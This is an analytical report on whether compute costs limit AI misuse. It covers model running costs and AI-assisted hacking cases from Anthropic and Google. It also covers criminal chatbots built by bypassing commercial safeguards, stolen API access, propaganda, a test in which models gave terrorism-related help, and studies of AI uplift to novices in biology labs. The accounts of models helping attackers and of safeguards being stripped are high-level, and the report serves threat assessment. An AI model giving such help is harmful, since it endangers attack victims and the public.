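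2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

AMD gives the size of the model's weight files as about 1.56 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least twelve chips. Chips usually come in servers of eight, so the smallest practical rental is two servers, or 16 chips. The remaining memory holds the text the model is working on.

GMI Cloud, a company that rents out chips, charges $2.60 an hour for an H200. Renting sixteen costs $41.60 an hour, or about $7,000 a week or $30,000 a month. Buying them would cost about $640,000 at the $40,000 quoted earlier for a high-end chip.

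Other chips change the price, but not by enough to help a poor attacker. AMD got K3 running on eight of its chips, each of which must hold at least 195 gigabytes. Spheron, another rental company, needs at least 32 of Nvidia's older H100s to run it, which would cost $64 an hour at GMI Cloud's price of $2 per chip. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving many users.

Most people who want to use K3 would do better to pay a host, which runs one copy for many customers and charges by the token. According to GMI Cloud, the price is $3 per million tokens the model reads and $15 per million it writes. The price for reading falls to $0.30 per million tokens when the host has saved the text from recent processing.

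Sixteen chips cost $41.60 an hour, and a customer could buy about 2.8 million tokens of output for the same money. A private copy is therefore cheaper only if it generates more than about 770 tokens per second around the clock, ignoring the cost of input tokens. Someone asking one question at a time would generate far fewer and would mostly be paying for idle chips.

An attacker who runs a private copy mainly gains secrecy, since a host can monitor its customers and ban them. But the developer of an open model cannot make every host do this, and there may be many hosts. GMI Cloud counted nine for Kimi K2.6, so a customer banned by one could try another.

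An attacker who insists on privacy can also settle for a slightly older model. K2.6 came out three months before K3 and costs less than half as much to run privately. It has a trillion parameters and fits on eight H100s, which together cost $16 an hour. Another way to save money is to keep K3's weights in ordinary computer memory. Featherless, a company that hosts open models, calculates that this would produce at most 11 tokens a second, which it considers fine for jobs left running overnight but not for agents. At that speed, writing 10 million tokens would take more than ten days.

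The best open models have become harder to run privately as they have grown. K2.6 needed about 620 gigabytes of memory in April, K3 needed two and a half times as much in July, and Franzen puts K3.1 Pro at 3 trillion parameters. Meanwhile, much smaller models have reached the level of ability that used to require a huge one.

### Models small enough for cheap hardware

A model with 30 billion parameters needs only 15 gigabytes of memory if each parameter is stored in 4 bits, so it fits on a good gaming graphics card. According to Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models*, as of August 2025, models small enough for consumer graphics cards were matching frontier models within a year or less.

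Epoch AI's scores from 2026 suggest that small models are still roughly that far behind. In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters. It scored 144.9, about the same as Claude Opus 4.1 from August 2025 but below OpenAI's o3 (147.3). Since o3 came out in April 2025, the small model was at least ten months behind the frontier. It scored 12 points below the best closed model of the time but only three below Kimi K2.5, which is nearly thirty times as large. Tests like these may overstate the abilities of small models, particularly if developers have tuned the models to the questions.

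In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) asks how much hardware someone would need to cause harm with models of under 30 billion parameters. Puri first looked at scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach a middling score of 35 per cent had fallen about tenfold in a year.

Puri then took real campaigns of disinformation, email fraud, voice cloning and deepfakes, and estimated how many texts, images and recordings an attacker would have to generate to repeat each one. To measure the computing required, Puri generated samples of each on a V100, an old Nvidia data-centre chip. For most campaigns, a single V100 or a high-end Apple desktop could handle much of the estimated range. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be more than enough for even the highest estimate for every campaign.

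One network of automated accounts produced roughly 50,000 to 100,000 posts about the Brexit referendum. At 50 tokens per post, 100,000 posts come to 5 million tokens. Generating them with Kimi K3 through a hosting company would cost $75, so an attacker wouldn't need a small model to keep the cost down. The advantage of a small model is that it can run on a home computer, where no company can see what it writes.

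Puri's simulation covers only how much material an attacker could generate, not whether anyone would believe it. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models of this size can carry out the campaigns, but cites some evidence that they could. In one experiment, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. Much of the data seems to date from around May 2025, and small models have improved since then.

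Puri's results probably don't extend to long hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 is far larger than any model in Puri's study, and on average it got only about a third of the way through AISI's simulated network. A model that runs on a gaming card would probably get less far.

### When running costs matter

Some people need only a few good answers. A host would charge someone $1.80 to ask K3 a hundred questions, if each question and each answer were 1,000 tokens long. At double the price, they would pay $3.60. The cost of compute can't be what stops this person, and a better model would help them far more than a cheaper one.

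An agent that works for hours uses many more tokens, but a single attempt is still affordable. AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated network. At the developers' list prices, an attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model averaged under a dollar per million tokens, probably because an agent mostly re-reads its own earlier work, and hosts charge little for that.

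DeepSeek V4-Pro's $1.19 attempts got less far than even those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was never at the cyber frontier. AISI's comparison on short tasks is fairer, because it includes only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. In the more capable pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

Giving a model more tokens can make it more successful, as in the AISI work described earlier, where larger budgets raised success on cyberattack tasks. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports a similar effect. GPT-5.3 Codex could solve half of the tasks that take human experts 3.1 hours. When the researchers gave it 10 million tokens to retry each task it had failed, it could solve half of the tasks that take experts 10.5 hours. Some of the gain may have come from the second try rather than the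 larger budget. At the average price of AISI's Opus attempts, 10 million tokens would cost less than $10.

The gains from using more tokens don't continue indefinitely. AISI measured how many steps each model completed on the simulated network as it used more tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from this whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Once more tokens stop helping, an attacker would need a better model.

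Actors with more money can also improve their chance of success by making repeated attempts. K3 completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts. If a twentieth of its tokens were output and the host charged the lowest rate for the rest, ten full attempts would cost roughly $1,000. That is more than the radicalised student has, but very little for the criminal group of five. Failure matters less in the simulation than on a real network, where early failures might alert the owner. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it starts after the attacker has already got into the network.

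Some attacks need a large outlay only once. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes from six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to develop and needed one click from the victim. An attacker could then use it on many people, without paying more for the model, until their browsers updated. Here too, the price could stop someone with a few hundred dollars but not an organised gang.

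The price matters more when every target needs its own long attempt. Attacking 1,000 different networks once each would cost $46,000 with GLM-5.2, or $85,000 with Opus. A group with $50,000 could barely afford to attack them all with GLM-5.2, and if the price doubled, it would have to drop nearly half of them. The cost of compute would therefore limit the scale of this group's operation but wouldn't prevent it.

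Running many agents continuously costs the most. An agent that generates 50 tokens a second with K3 costs $2.70 an hour in output tokens. A thousand of them would cost $2,700 an hour, or almost $65,000 a day, excluding input tokens. The same hourly spending would rent about 1,000 H200s. The criminal group would use up even a $1 million budget in a little over two weeks, while a small state that spends more than $10 million on a project could run the agents for five months.

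## What AI have criminals and extremists actually used?

Most criminals and extremists known to have used AI used an unmodified model, often a closed one run by a leading company. Others adapted published models, mainly to make sexual images of real people. None of the groups described below trained a model from scratch. They rarely seem to have lacked compute, partly because many ran their attacks on compute that someone else was paying for.

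### Criminal chatbots

In 2023 a seller on criminal forums began offering WormGPT, a chatbot without restrictions. According to SlashNext, the security firm that publicised it, the seller built WormGPT on GPT-J and claimed to have trained it further on data about malware. GPT-J is a model with 6 billion parameters that EleutherAI published in 2021.

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models slightly larger than GPT-J, which would cost around $38,000 each at the prices used earlier. A criminal group of five could pay that, so the price of pretraining doesn't explain why the seller started from somebody else's model. But GPT-J was free, and a model of that size built from scratch would have been no better.

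Later sellers reused the WormGPT name for chatbots built on stronger models. In 2025, researchers at the security firm Cato Networks found that one ran on xAI's Grok and another on Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found in February that another service, Xanthorox, relied on commercial models whose safeguards the operators had bypassed, although its seller presented it as an independent model.

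Some sellers of AI access cheat their customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap access to Claude. The group secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and its software stole the customers' Anthropic login details to sell to other resellers.

These sellers mostly offer a way around safeguards and identity checks. A gang that had trained its own strong model could sell something much more valuable, but the one seller here who claimed to have such a model didn't. This is only weak evidence that no such gang exists, since a gang could keep its model to itself. It would still need the money, engineers and thousands of chips described earlier, and its model might be worse than a free one.

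### Sexual deepfakes

The clearest case of cheap, large-scale adaptation involves image generators. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found almost 35,000 publicly downloadable versions of these models, each fine-tuned to depict a particular real person. Most were on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Women made up 96 per cent of the people depicted, who ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

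Making one of these versions can take as little as 15 minutes, with 20 pictures and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which a good gaming computer has. Renting a data-centre chip for 15 minutes would cost about 50 cents at $2 an hour. Making compute free or doubling its price would make no difference to someone doing this, and most users didn't do the training themselves.

Hawkins and colleagues worked from the models' names, tags and descriptions. Their figures don't show how many images people made. Not every version was meant for sexual images, though many of the descriptions indicated that purpose. The sites' rules already prohibited such models.

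Adapting an image model is so easy because it takes little compute and only a handful of photographs, often from the victim's own social media, and because the user can see at a glance whether the result looks right. Someone trying to teach a language model laboratory skills has neither suitable data so close to hand nor such a quick way to check the result. The nearest equivalent for language models is the more than 6,500 ready-modified versions on Hugging Face, but these are much harder to connect to particular crimes.

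### Break-ins with closed models

Anthropic's report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Four of its hacking cases show what small groups did with Claude and how they got access. Several involve API keys, which are codes that let a program use a model at the account holder's expense.

| Who | How they got access | What they did | How far they got |
|---|---|---|---|
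| One French-speaking political activist | Stolen keys for the whole month | Attacked 42 parties, media outlets, think tanks and their suppliers | Inside at least 14 of them |
| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Their own accounts, then victims' keys | Searched 1.8 million Android apps for login details and broke into companies | Took the data of about 200 organisations through one software supplier |
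| A Russian-speaking extortionist | Their own keys, then victims' keys | Attacked about 30 AI companies in four days | Stole one AI vendor's keys, but never reached the unreleased Claude model they wanted |
| A Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates | Accounts that Anthropic later banned | Targeted about 50 organisations and searched network equipment for unknown flaws | Found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month |

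The activist's campaign is the most striking, because one person did all of it. The activist used Claude to develop an attack on an undocumented weakness in WordPress, the website software, and took about 140,000 records, including political opinions, from a campaign management platform. They then built a search engine, filled it with tens of millions of rows of stolen data, and published it so that anyone could look up people connected to the political movement the activist opposed.

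AISI paid about $85 for each attempt by Opus on its simulated network, so one attempt on each of the activist's 42 targets would have cost about $3,600. The month of real work probably used much more compute than that. An organised gang could easily afford it, but the cost might have limited a single activist with nothing to sell. Stealing keys may therefore have removed a compute barrier as well as hiding who was responsible.

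SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) reports that a group called TeamPCP used an AI coding chatbot and a set of instructions to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a program for attacking a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. It was the first such program that Google believed a criminal group had developed with AI. The criminals planned to use it on a mass scale, but Google's discovery may have prevented that. The program bypassed only the second login check, so attackers still needed a valid username and password for each target.

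Anthropic concludes that the main difference between state and criminal hackers is now intent, because AI gives both the same abilities. Its cases only partly support this. The extortionist had a history of breaking into hotel booking and financial platforms, and one of the two undergraduates had been an intern at a security company. AI seems to have let people who already knew something about hacking do the work of a much larger team, rather than turning complete beginners into hackers.

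Anthropic found a similar pattern in a larger dataset of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Technical skill no longer separated high-risk from low-risk users. The main difference was now orchestration, roughly the ability to get AI agents to carry out the steps of an attack with little supervision. The most common use was making offensive tools such as malware, which 67.3 per cent of the accounts did, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

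The hacking operations in Anthropic's report began with stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and deceptive emails, as such operations did before AI, and none depended on an entirely new kind of attack. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and worked out how to make money from them, and in several of the most serious cases a person directed every step. AI reduced the work needed to attack each victim, so attackers could go after more victims, including some that had not been worth the effort before.

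The quality of the available models also held attackers back. The extortionist tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version of Claude, and all failed. More money would not have given him or her access, because Anthropic wasn't selling that version. Anthropic found nobody using its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, for cyberattacks, and says safeguards greatly reduce what those models will do. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus instead.

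### When the victim pays for the compute

Security researchers call the theft of access to language models "LLMjacking". The thief gets into a company's cloud account, often with login details left in public code, and runs models at the company's expense. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes what Google and its security firm Mandiant found in incidents in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. In several of these, the victim had never switched on the AI services that the thief used.

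In some cases, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day. One thief sent a model more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, about 17 a second. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that some organisations had run up $1 million in charges before they cut off the thief's access.

A theft of $100,000 in a day could pay for about 1,500 of the Kimi K3 agents priced earlier, until somebody notices the theft. The criminal group of five could otherwise afford that many agents for only a week or two.

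Thieves also resell access by combining stolen keys into a single service, which Google calls an "LLM Mixer", so their customers don't have to break into anything themselves. One such service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and shifted almost $1 million of its costs to one victim. At that price, even the radicalised student could afford more than a year, provided the seller was honest and the keys kept working.

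Other thieves look for models running on poorly protected servers. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the firm Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attacks on decoys it had set up to look like exposed AI services, according to Techzine. The firm linked the attacks to three connected groups that found exposed services, checked them and sold access. Other people can exploit free trials by using automated tools to register one account after another.

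The price of stolen AI access gives some support to the idea that criminals steal compute because they can't afford it. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports that underground prices for compromised AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, and that attackers steal access when buying it is too expensive. One intruder set up AI services and powerful chips in a victim's cloud, then tried to get more chips.

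But Anthropic lists two other benefits of stealing a key besides free compute. Thieves can sell the key, and anything they do with it appears to come from its legitimate owner. If official prices fell, thieves who resell keys would lose most of their business, since customers would have little reason to pay a criminal for a discount. Those who use stolen keys to hide their identity would still want them even if model use were free.

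Doubling the official price would also affect these actors less than it would affect honest customers. The victim would get the larger bill, and the thief would notice only if the account reached the victim's spending limit sooner and was cut off. The doubled-price test of whether cost is a binding barrier assumes that attackers pay for what they use, which many don't.

### Scams and propaganda

Fraud and propaganda can be done with less capable models than hacking. Anthropic (2025) described a chatbot for romance scams, a store for stolen payment cards and a service that creates false identities, all of which used AI. The company's 2026 report also describes a network of fake dating apps. All of these crimes were possible without AI, but AI makes it easier to write convincingly to many victims, including in languages the criminals don't speak.

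Anthropic traced one propaganda network to an advertising agency in France that apparently worked for paying clients with different political views. The agency used Claude to write stories for about 70 fake news websites, and more than 250 fake accounts on X commented on them. The agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. If each was 1,000 tokens long, generating all of them with Kimi K3 would cost about $130.

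Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response, and it found no sign that they had spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts. Anthropic stopped the operation early, so the operation might have found readers later. Still, of the nine propaganda operations in the report, those with the widest genuine reach distributed their material through state media, including radio and television stations. The text was already nearly free at $130, and making it cheaper would not provide a radio station or readers who trust the source.

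### What extremists have done with AI

Extremists who want advice from a chatbot need almost no compute. They do need the model to answer, and models often do. In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorists' use of the internet, published a pilot test of 27 models, four closed and 23 open-weight. It asked them for help with various terrorist activities and graded nearly 2,500 responses. About a third gave meaningful help beyond what an ordinary search would return.

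The models fully refused 57 per cent of the time. In another 15 per cent of cases, they warned that the request was harmful and then answered it anyway. They complied 17 per cent of the time when the stated purpose was harmful, compared with 42 per cent when the same request was presented as research. They refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two thirds of those about avoiding detection and planning operations.

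Each test was a single question with no follow-up, so a persistent user would probably get more help. Two models that third parties had modified to stop them refusing complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Among the rest, closed models weren't consistently safer than open-weight ones. The two safest were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi.

The pilot measures what models will provide, but not what terrorists can do with it. Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a record of incidents, which by July contained more than 30 cases in which someone used AI for practical help with a real plot or attack. These cases involved at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. The record doesn't show how many of those people would have died if the attackers had used a search engine instead.

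Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argued in 2026 that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. They say that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is accessible, cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Most plots by the European cells that Oftedal studied cost less than $10,000, which fits that preference.

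The director of Tech Against Terrorism accepts most of this reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. An open-weight model without refusals is itself cheap, simple and adaptable, and nobody can monitor how it is used. That is a good reason to expect terrorists to adopt such models, though adopting them wouldn't necessarily make attacks deadlier.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, offer a useful way to separate these questions. They treat the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as a product:

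expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × severity

They judge that AI help with planning will probably raise the first two, because it gives someone working alone guidance that used to require contact with a network. They are less sure about severity, since someone still has to carry out the plan in the physical world. They judge only the direction of each change, so the effects could be small.

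Both sides could therefore be partly right. AI might have changed few outcomes so far but still kept some attackers from giving up. Thirty cases without a comparison group are not enough to tell.

Some skills also spread without any help from AI. Kempkey and colleagues give the example of Mexican drug cartels, whose drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. People linked to cartels have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, though the attacks had started to increase before this was reported. People who move between conflicts in this way bring practical experience, which a chatbot can't fully provide.

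### What the record leaves out

Most of the published evidence of misuse comes from AI companies, which can see how their own services are used. Anthropic reads what people ask Claude, and Google can examine how people use Gemini. Nobody can do the same for a model running on a criminal's own computer. This evidence therefore overstates the share of attackers who use closed models, by an unknown amount.

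Investigators usually discover malicious use of open models only when the users leave a trace elsewhere. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that malware from the Russian-linked hacking group APT28 used open models hosted on Hugging Face to write commands for stealing files. Investigators could discover this because the malware had to contact an outside service. If the group had run the same models on its own server, identifying them would have been much harder.

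Even when investigators have an attacker's code, they may not know which AI model, if any, helped write it. Google inferred that a model had helped write the criminals' zero-day exploit because the code was full of textbook explanations and included an invented severity score. Google didn't believe the model was Gemini, but it didn't identify which model it was.

The selection is biased in other ways too. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and new, so they aren't typical misuse. The 832 banned accounts belong to people it caught, who may be more careless than those it didn't catch. AI companies might also prefer to publish cases they stopped, and Google sells security services to the kind of company that LLMjacking affects.

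Google's judgement changed during the year. In February it had not yet seen state hackers or propaganda groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". The November edition from Google Threat Intelligence Group, subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, describes attackers moving from simple requests to teams of autonomous agents. Even conclusions from early 2026 may already be out of date.

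The market for stolen accounts gives some evidence that doesn't depend on what one company can see of its own users. Criminals can download strong open models for free and pay a host a small amount to run them, yet they pay rising prices for stolen access to commercial services. I think the most natural explanation is that the best closed models are still noticeably better for their purposes, and many criminals would rather have a better model than cheaper compute, though some may find the commercial services more convenient.

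## What stands between a capable model and a biological or chemical weapon?

A hacker can carry out an entire attack from a computer, and a good AI model can do much of the work. But someone who wants a biological or chemical weapon still has most of the work to do after getting good advice. They need materials, equipment, the practical skill to use them, and time. They also have to keep suppliers, neighbours and the police from noticing, and avoid poisoning or infecting themselves.

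Mistakes are also harder to recover from in a laboratory than in hacking. A hacker can often retry with little time or expense, but an experiment may take days to fail, use up materials and leave no clear sign of what went wrong. Cheaper compute therefore lets a hacker make more attempts, but it gives someone in a laboratory only more advice between experiments.

This also makes the physical risks harder to study. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a randomised trial in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges, which resemble parts of a real attack fairly closely. A comparable test in biology needs a laboratory and weeks of each participant's time. METR (2026) puts the cost of the largest one at $1.9 million.

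### What Aum Shinrikyo couldn't do

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that materials, equipment and written instructions aren't enough to make a biological weapon. Much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, and a programme's success depends partly on how well its scientists work together and learn from each other. James Revill and Catherine Jefferson (2014) also write about tacit knowledge and biological weapons. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, describes three kinds of tacit knowledge from this literature: judgement that experts could write down but often don't, physical skill, and knowledge spread across a team.

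The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that had trained scientists and far more money than most terrorists. Its chief biologist had done graduate work in virology, and its chief chemist had a master's degree in chemistry. In the early 1990s, the cult tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, but these attempts apparently killed nobody. In one case, it released a strain of anthrax bacteria that is used in animal vaccines and is generally harmless to people.

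Aum Shinrikyo did better with chemical weapons than with biological ones. Its members killed people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The subway attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, but the sarin was impure and the method of release was crude, so far fewer people died than could have. The cult also built a plant to produce sarin by the tonne, but never got it working properly. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), judged the biological programme a failure but thought the chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack suggested.

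Aum's record only partly supports the tacit-knowledge argument. Its use of a harmless strain looks more like a gap in ordinary knowledge, which a well-informed adviser might have filled. The failed plant is a better example of missing practical experience. Bad leadership also contributed, as Nehorayoff and colleagues concluded. Money and science degrees weren't enough for Aum in the 1990s, but it had no AI model to ask for help.

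### Models that troubleshoot

A common reply to the tacit-knowledge argument is that models can now help troubleshoot experiments as well as provide instructions. A user can describe a failed experiment or upload a photograph of it and ask what went wrong, a question novices used to need a mentor to answer.

Tests of the models support this. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models were up to 90 per cent better than human experts at giving troubleshooting advice for laboratory work. They had also overtaken people with PhDs on open-ended questions in biology, and were quickly catching up in chemistry. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

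The institute also asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those with only the internet. The institute graded the protocols on a ten-point scale and tested a selection in a laboratory to check that the grades were meaningful.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the AISI as saying that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. But that statement alone doesn't show how many would have succeeded without one.

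### Novices on paper and at the bench

Two studies published in February 2026 compared novices with and without AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), mostly from the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, tested them on written and computer tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), mostly from the non-profit Active Site, tested them in a laboratory. In both studies, participants given AI had access to leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the difference in results.

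| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices |
| Work | Eight sets of written and computer tasks | Five laboratory tasks |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Measure of success | Correct answers | Completing the three core tasks |
| Internet only | About 5% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI | Over 17% | 5.2% |

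In the written study, novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. On a test of practical virology problems, novices with AI scored 27.7 per cent, compared with 22.2 per cent for experts and 5.1 per cent for novices with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate overall, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, an increase of about three and a half times.

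AI did not help participants with a long virology problem, and the group without it scored slightly higher. The researchers had given everyone the most important paper on the subject, and they suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage. If so, much of AI's benefit on such tasks came from finding the right source.

In the laboratory study, participants had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Together these tasks stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, but apart from safety training, it told participants what to achieve without telling them how. The companies had switched off the models' safety filters.

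Only four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. But the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

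The trial was also less sensitive than planned. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The result makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

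A lack of compute clearly did not hold these novices back. The heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which would cost $21 even if every token were billed at the Kimi K3 output price quoted earlier. People who used more tokens weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task for which the researchers tested this. Even with free tokens, the novices would still have needed the laboratory, the materials and the eight weeks.

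### Why the gains shrank

One reason is that completing several tasks is less likely than completing any one of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls completing all the core tasks the trial's most demanding measure. Someone with a 40 per cent chance at each of three independent tasks would have only about a 6 per cent chance of completing all three. One failed step can ruin a laboratory project, whereas a person answering written questions gets credit for every correct answer.

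Novices may also not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Experts write most biology tests, using technical terms a beginner might not think of. In the laboratory, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The AI group's trust in the models fell between weeks two and eight, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

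Laboratory results are also messier than most test questions. Partly for this reason, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduced 100 tasks that use raw data from routine experiments. The company notes that tests built on charts and images chosen for scientific papers can miss the ambiguity of everyday work.

A later analysis of participants' conversations and notebooks suggests that bad advice was also a major cause. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) describes work by SecureBio and RAND on the DNA task, whose first step, choosing components, needs no manual skill. The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right components, but many had also requested wrong ones and then used them. Only 29 people ended up with both the right components and the right method, and 12 of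 those succeeded.

This makes the manual work look easier, since the success rate rises from 21 per cent (12 out of 56) to 41 per cent (12 out of 29). Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that both the models' mistakes and a lack of practical skill kept the success rate down. They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

The analysis weakens the case for treating the 2025 result as a lasting limit on what novices can do with AI. But it can't show that the other participants would have succeeded with better advice, since they might have failed at the lab work anyway. Bad AI advice also can't explain why the internet group, which received none, did no better.

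### How long the skill takes to learn

"Tacit knowledge" covers skills that vary greatly in difficulty. According to Jia and colleagues, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Following a whole procedure correctly and recognising common problems takes weeks to months, and diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard.

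The laboratory trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells within eight weeks without a teacher, although the researchers had expected that to be difficult. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, even with a laboratory and materials provided, and they never had to combine the tasks into one project. A lone novice who had to set up a laboratory in secret would be much less likely to succeed. Still, a success rate of about 6 per cent is less reassuring if many people try.

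The low success rate surprised most experts. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict it, including biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasts. Their median prediction was that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40 per cent.

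After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7 per cent of an AI group to succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11 per cent in a repeat in 2030. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, but they said they would raise it to 0.7 per cent if success rates in a repeat were 25 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without. Given what Rodriguez and colleagues found about newer models, the forecast of 7 per cent may be too low.

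A repeat of the trial would help settle the question, but none with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December. The closest is a small written study in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Before releasing its model Beam, the company had novices plan how to reconstruct a virus with the help of either Beam or Kimi K3, without telling them which model they had. It then checked their plans against a list of 14 things a workable protocol should contain. The study measured marginal risk, since its comparison group had a strong existing model and not just the internet, but its results weren't statistically significant and it involved no laboratory work. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

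These trials all concern biology, so they provide little evidence about chemical weapons. Aum's record suggests that a group with trained chemists may find chemical weapons easier to make than biological ones.

### People who already have the skills

A trained biologist starts with much of what the novices lacked. The radicalised microbiology student described earlier has a university laboratory and knows how to use it, so better advice could help the student more than it would help a beginner. Yet published laboratory trials have tested novices. METR notes that expert teams are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when the work is new.

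The known cases of worrying use also involve trained people. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Gounder (2026) reports five such cases in *Anthropic report*. The work could have supported a weapon, but that isn't evidence that the scientists intended to make one. They had the training that the novices lacked, and they were using a commercial chatbot, so the price of compute probably wasn't an obstacle for them.

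### Models built for biology

Scientists also use models trained on biological data instead of ordinary text. Some predict the shape of a protein, and others propose new proteins or stretches of DNA. These models need much less compute than frontier language models, so a dangerous model that a small group could train from scratch would most likely be one of them.

Evo 2, an open model from the Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, learned from about 9 trillion base pairs, the units of DNA, according to Igiogbe (2026), in *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?*. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and treats each base pair as a token, so the formula used earlier gives:

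6 × 40 billion × 9 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

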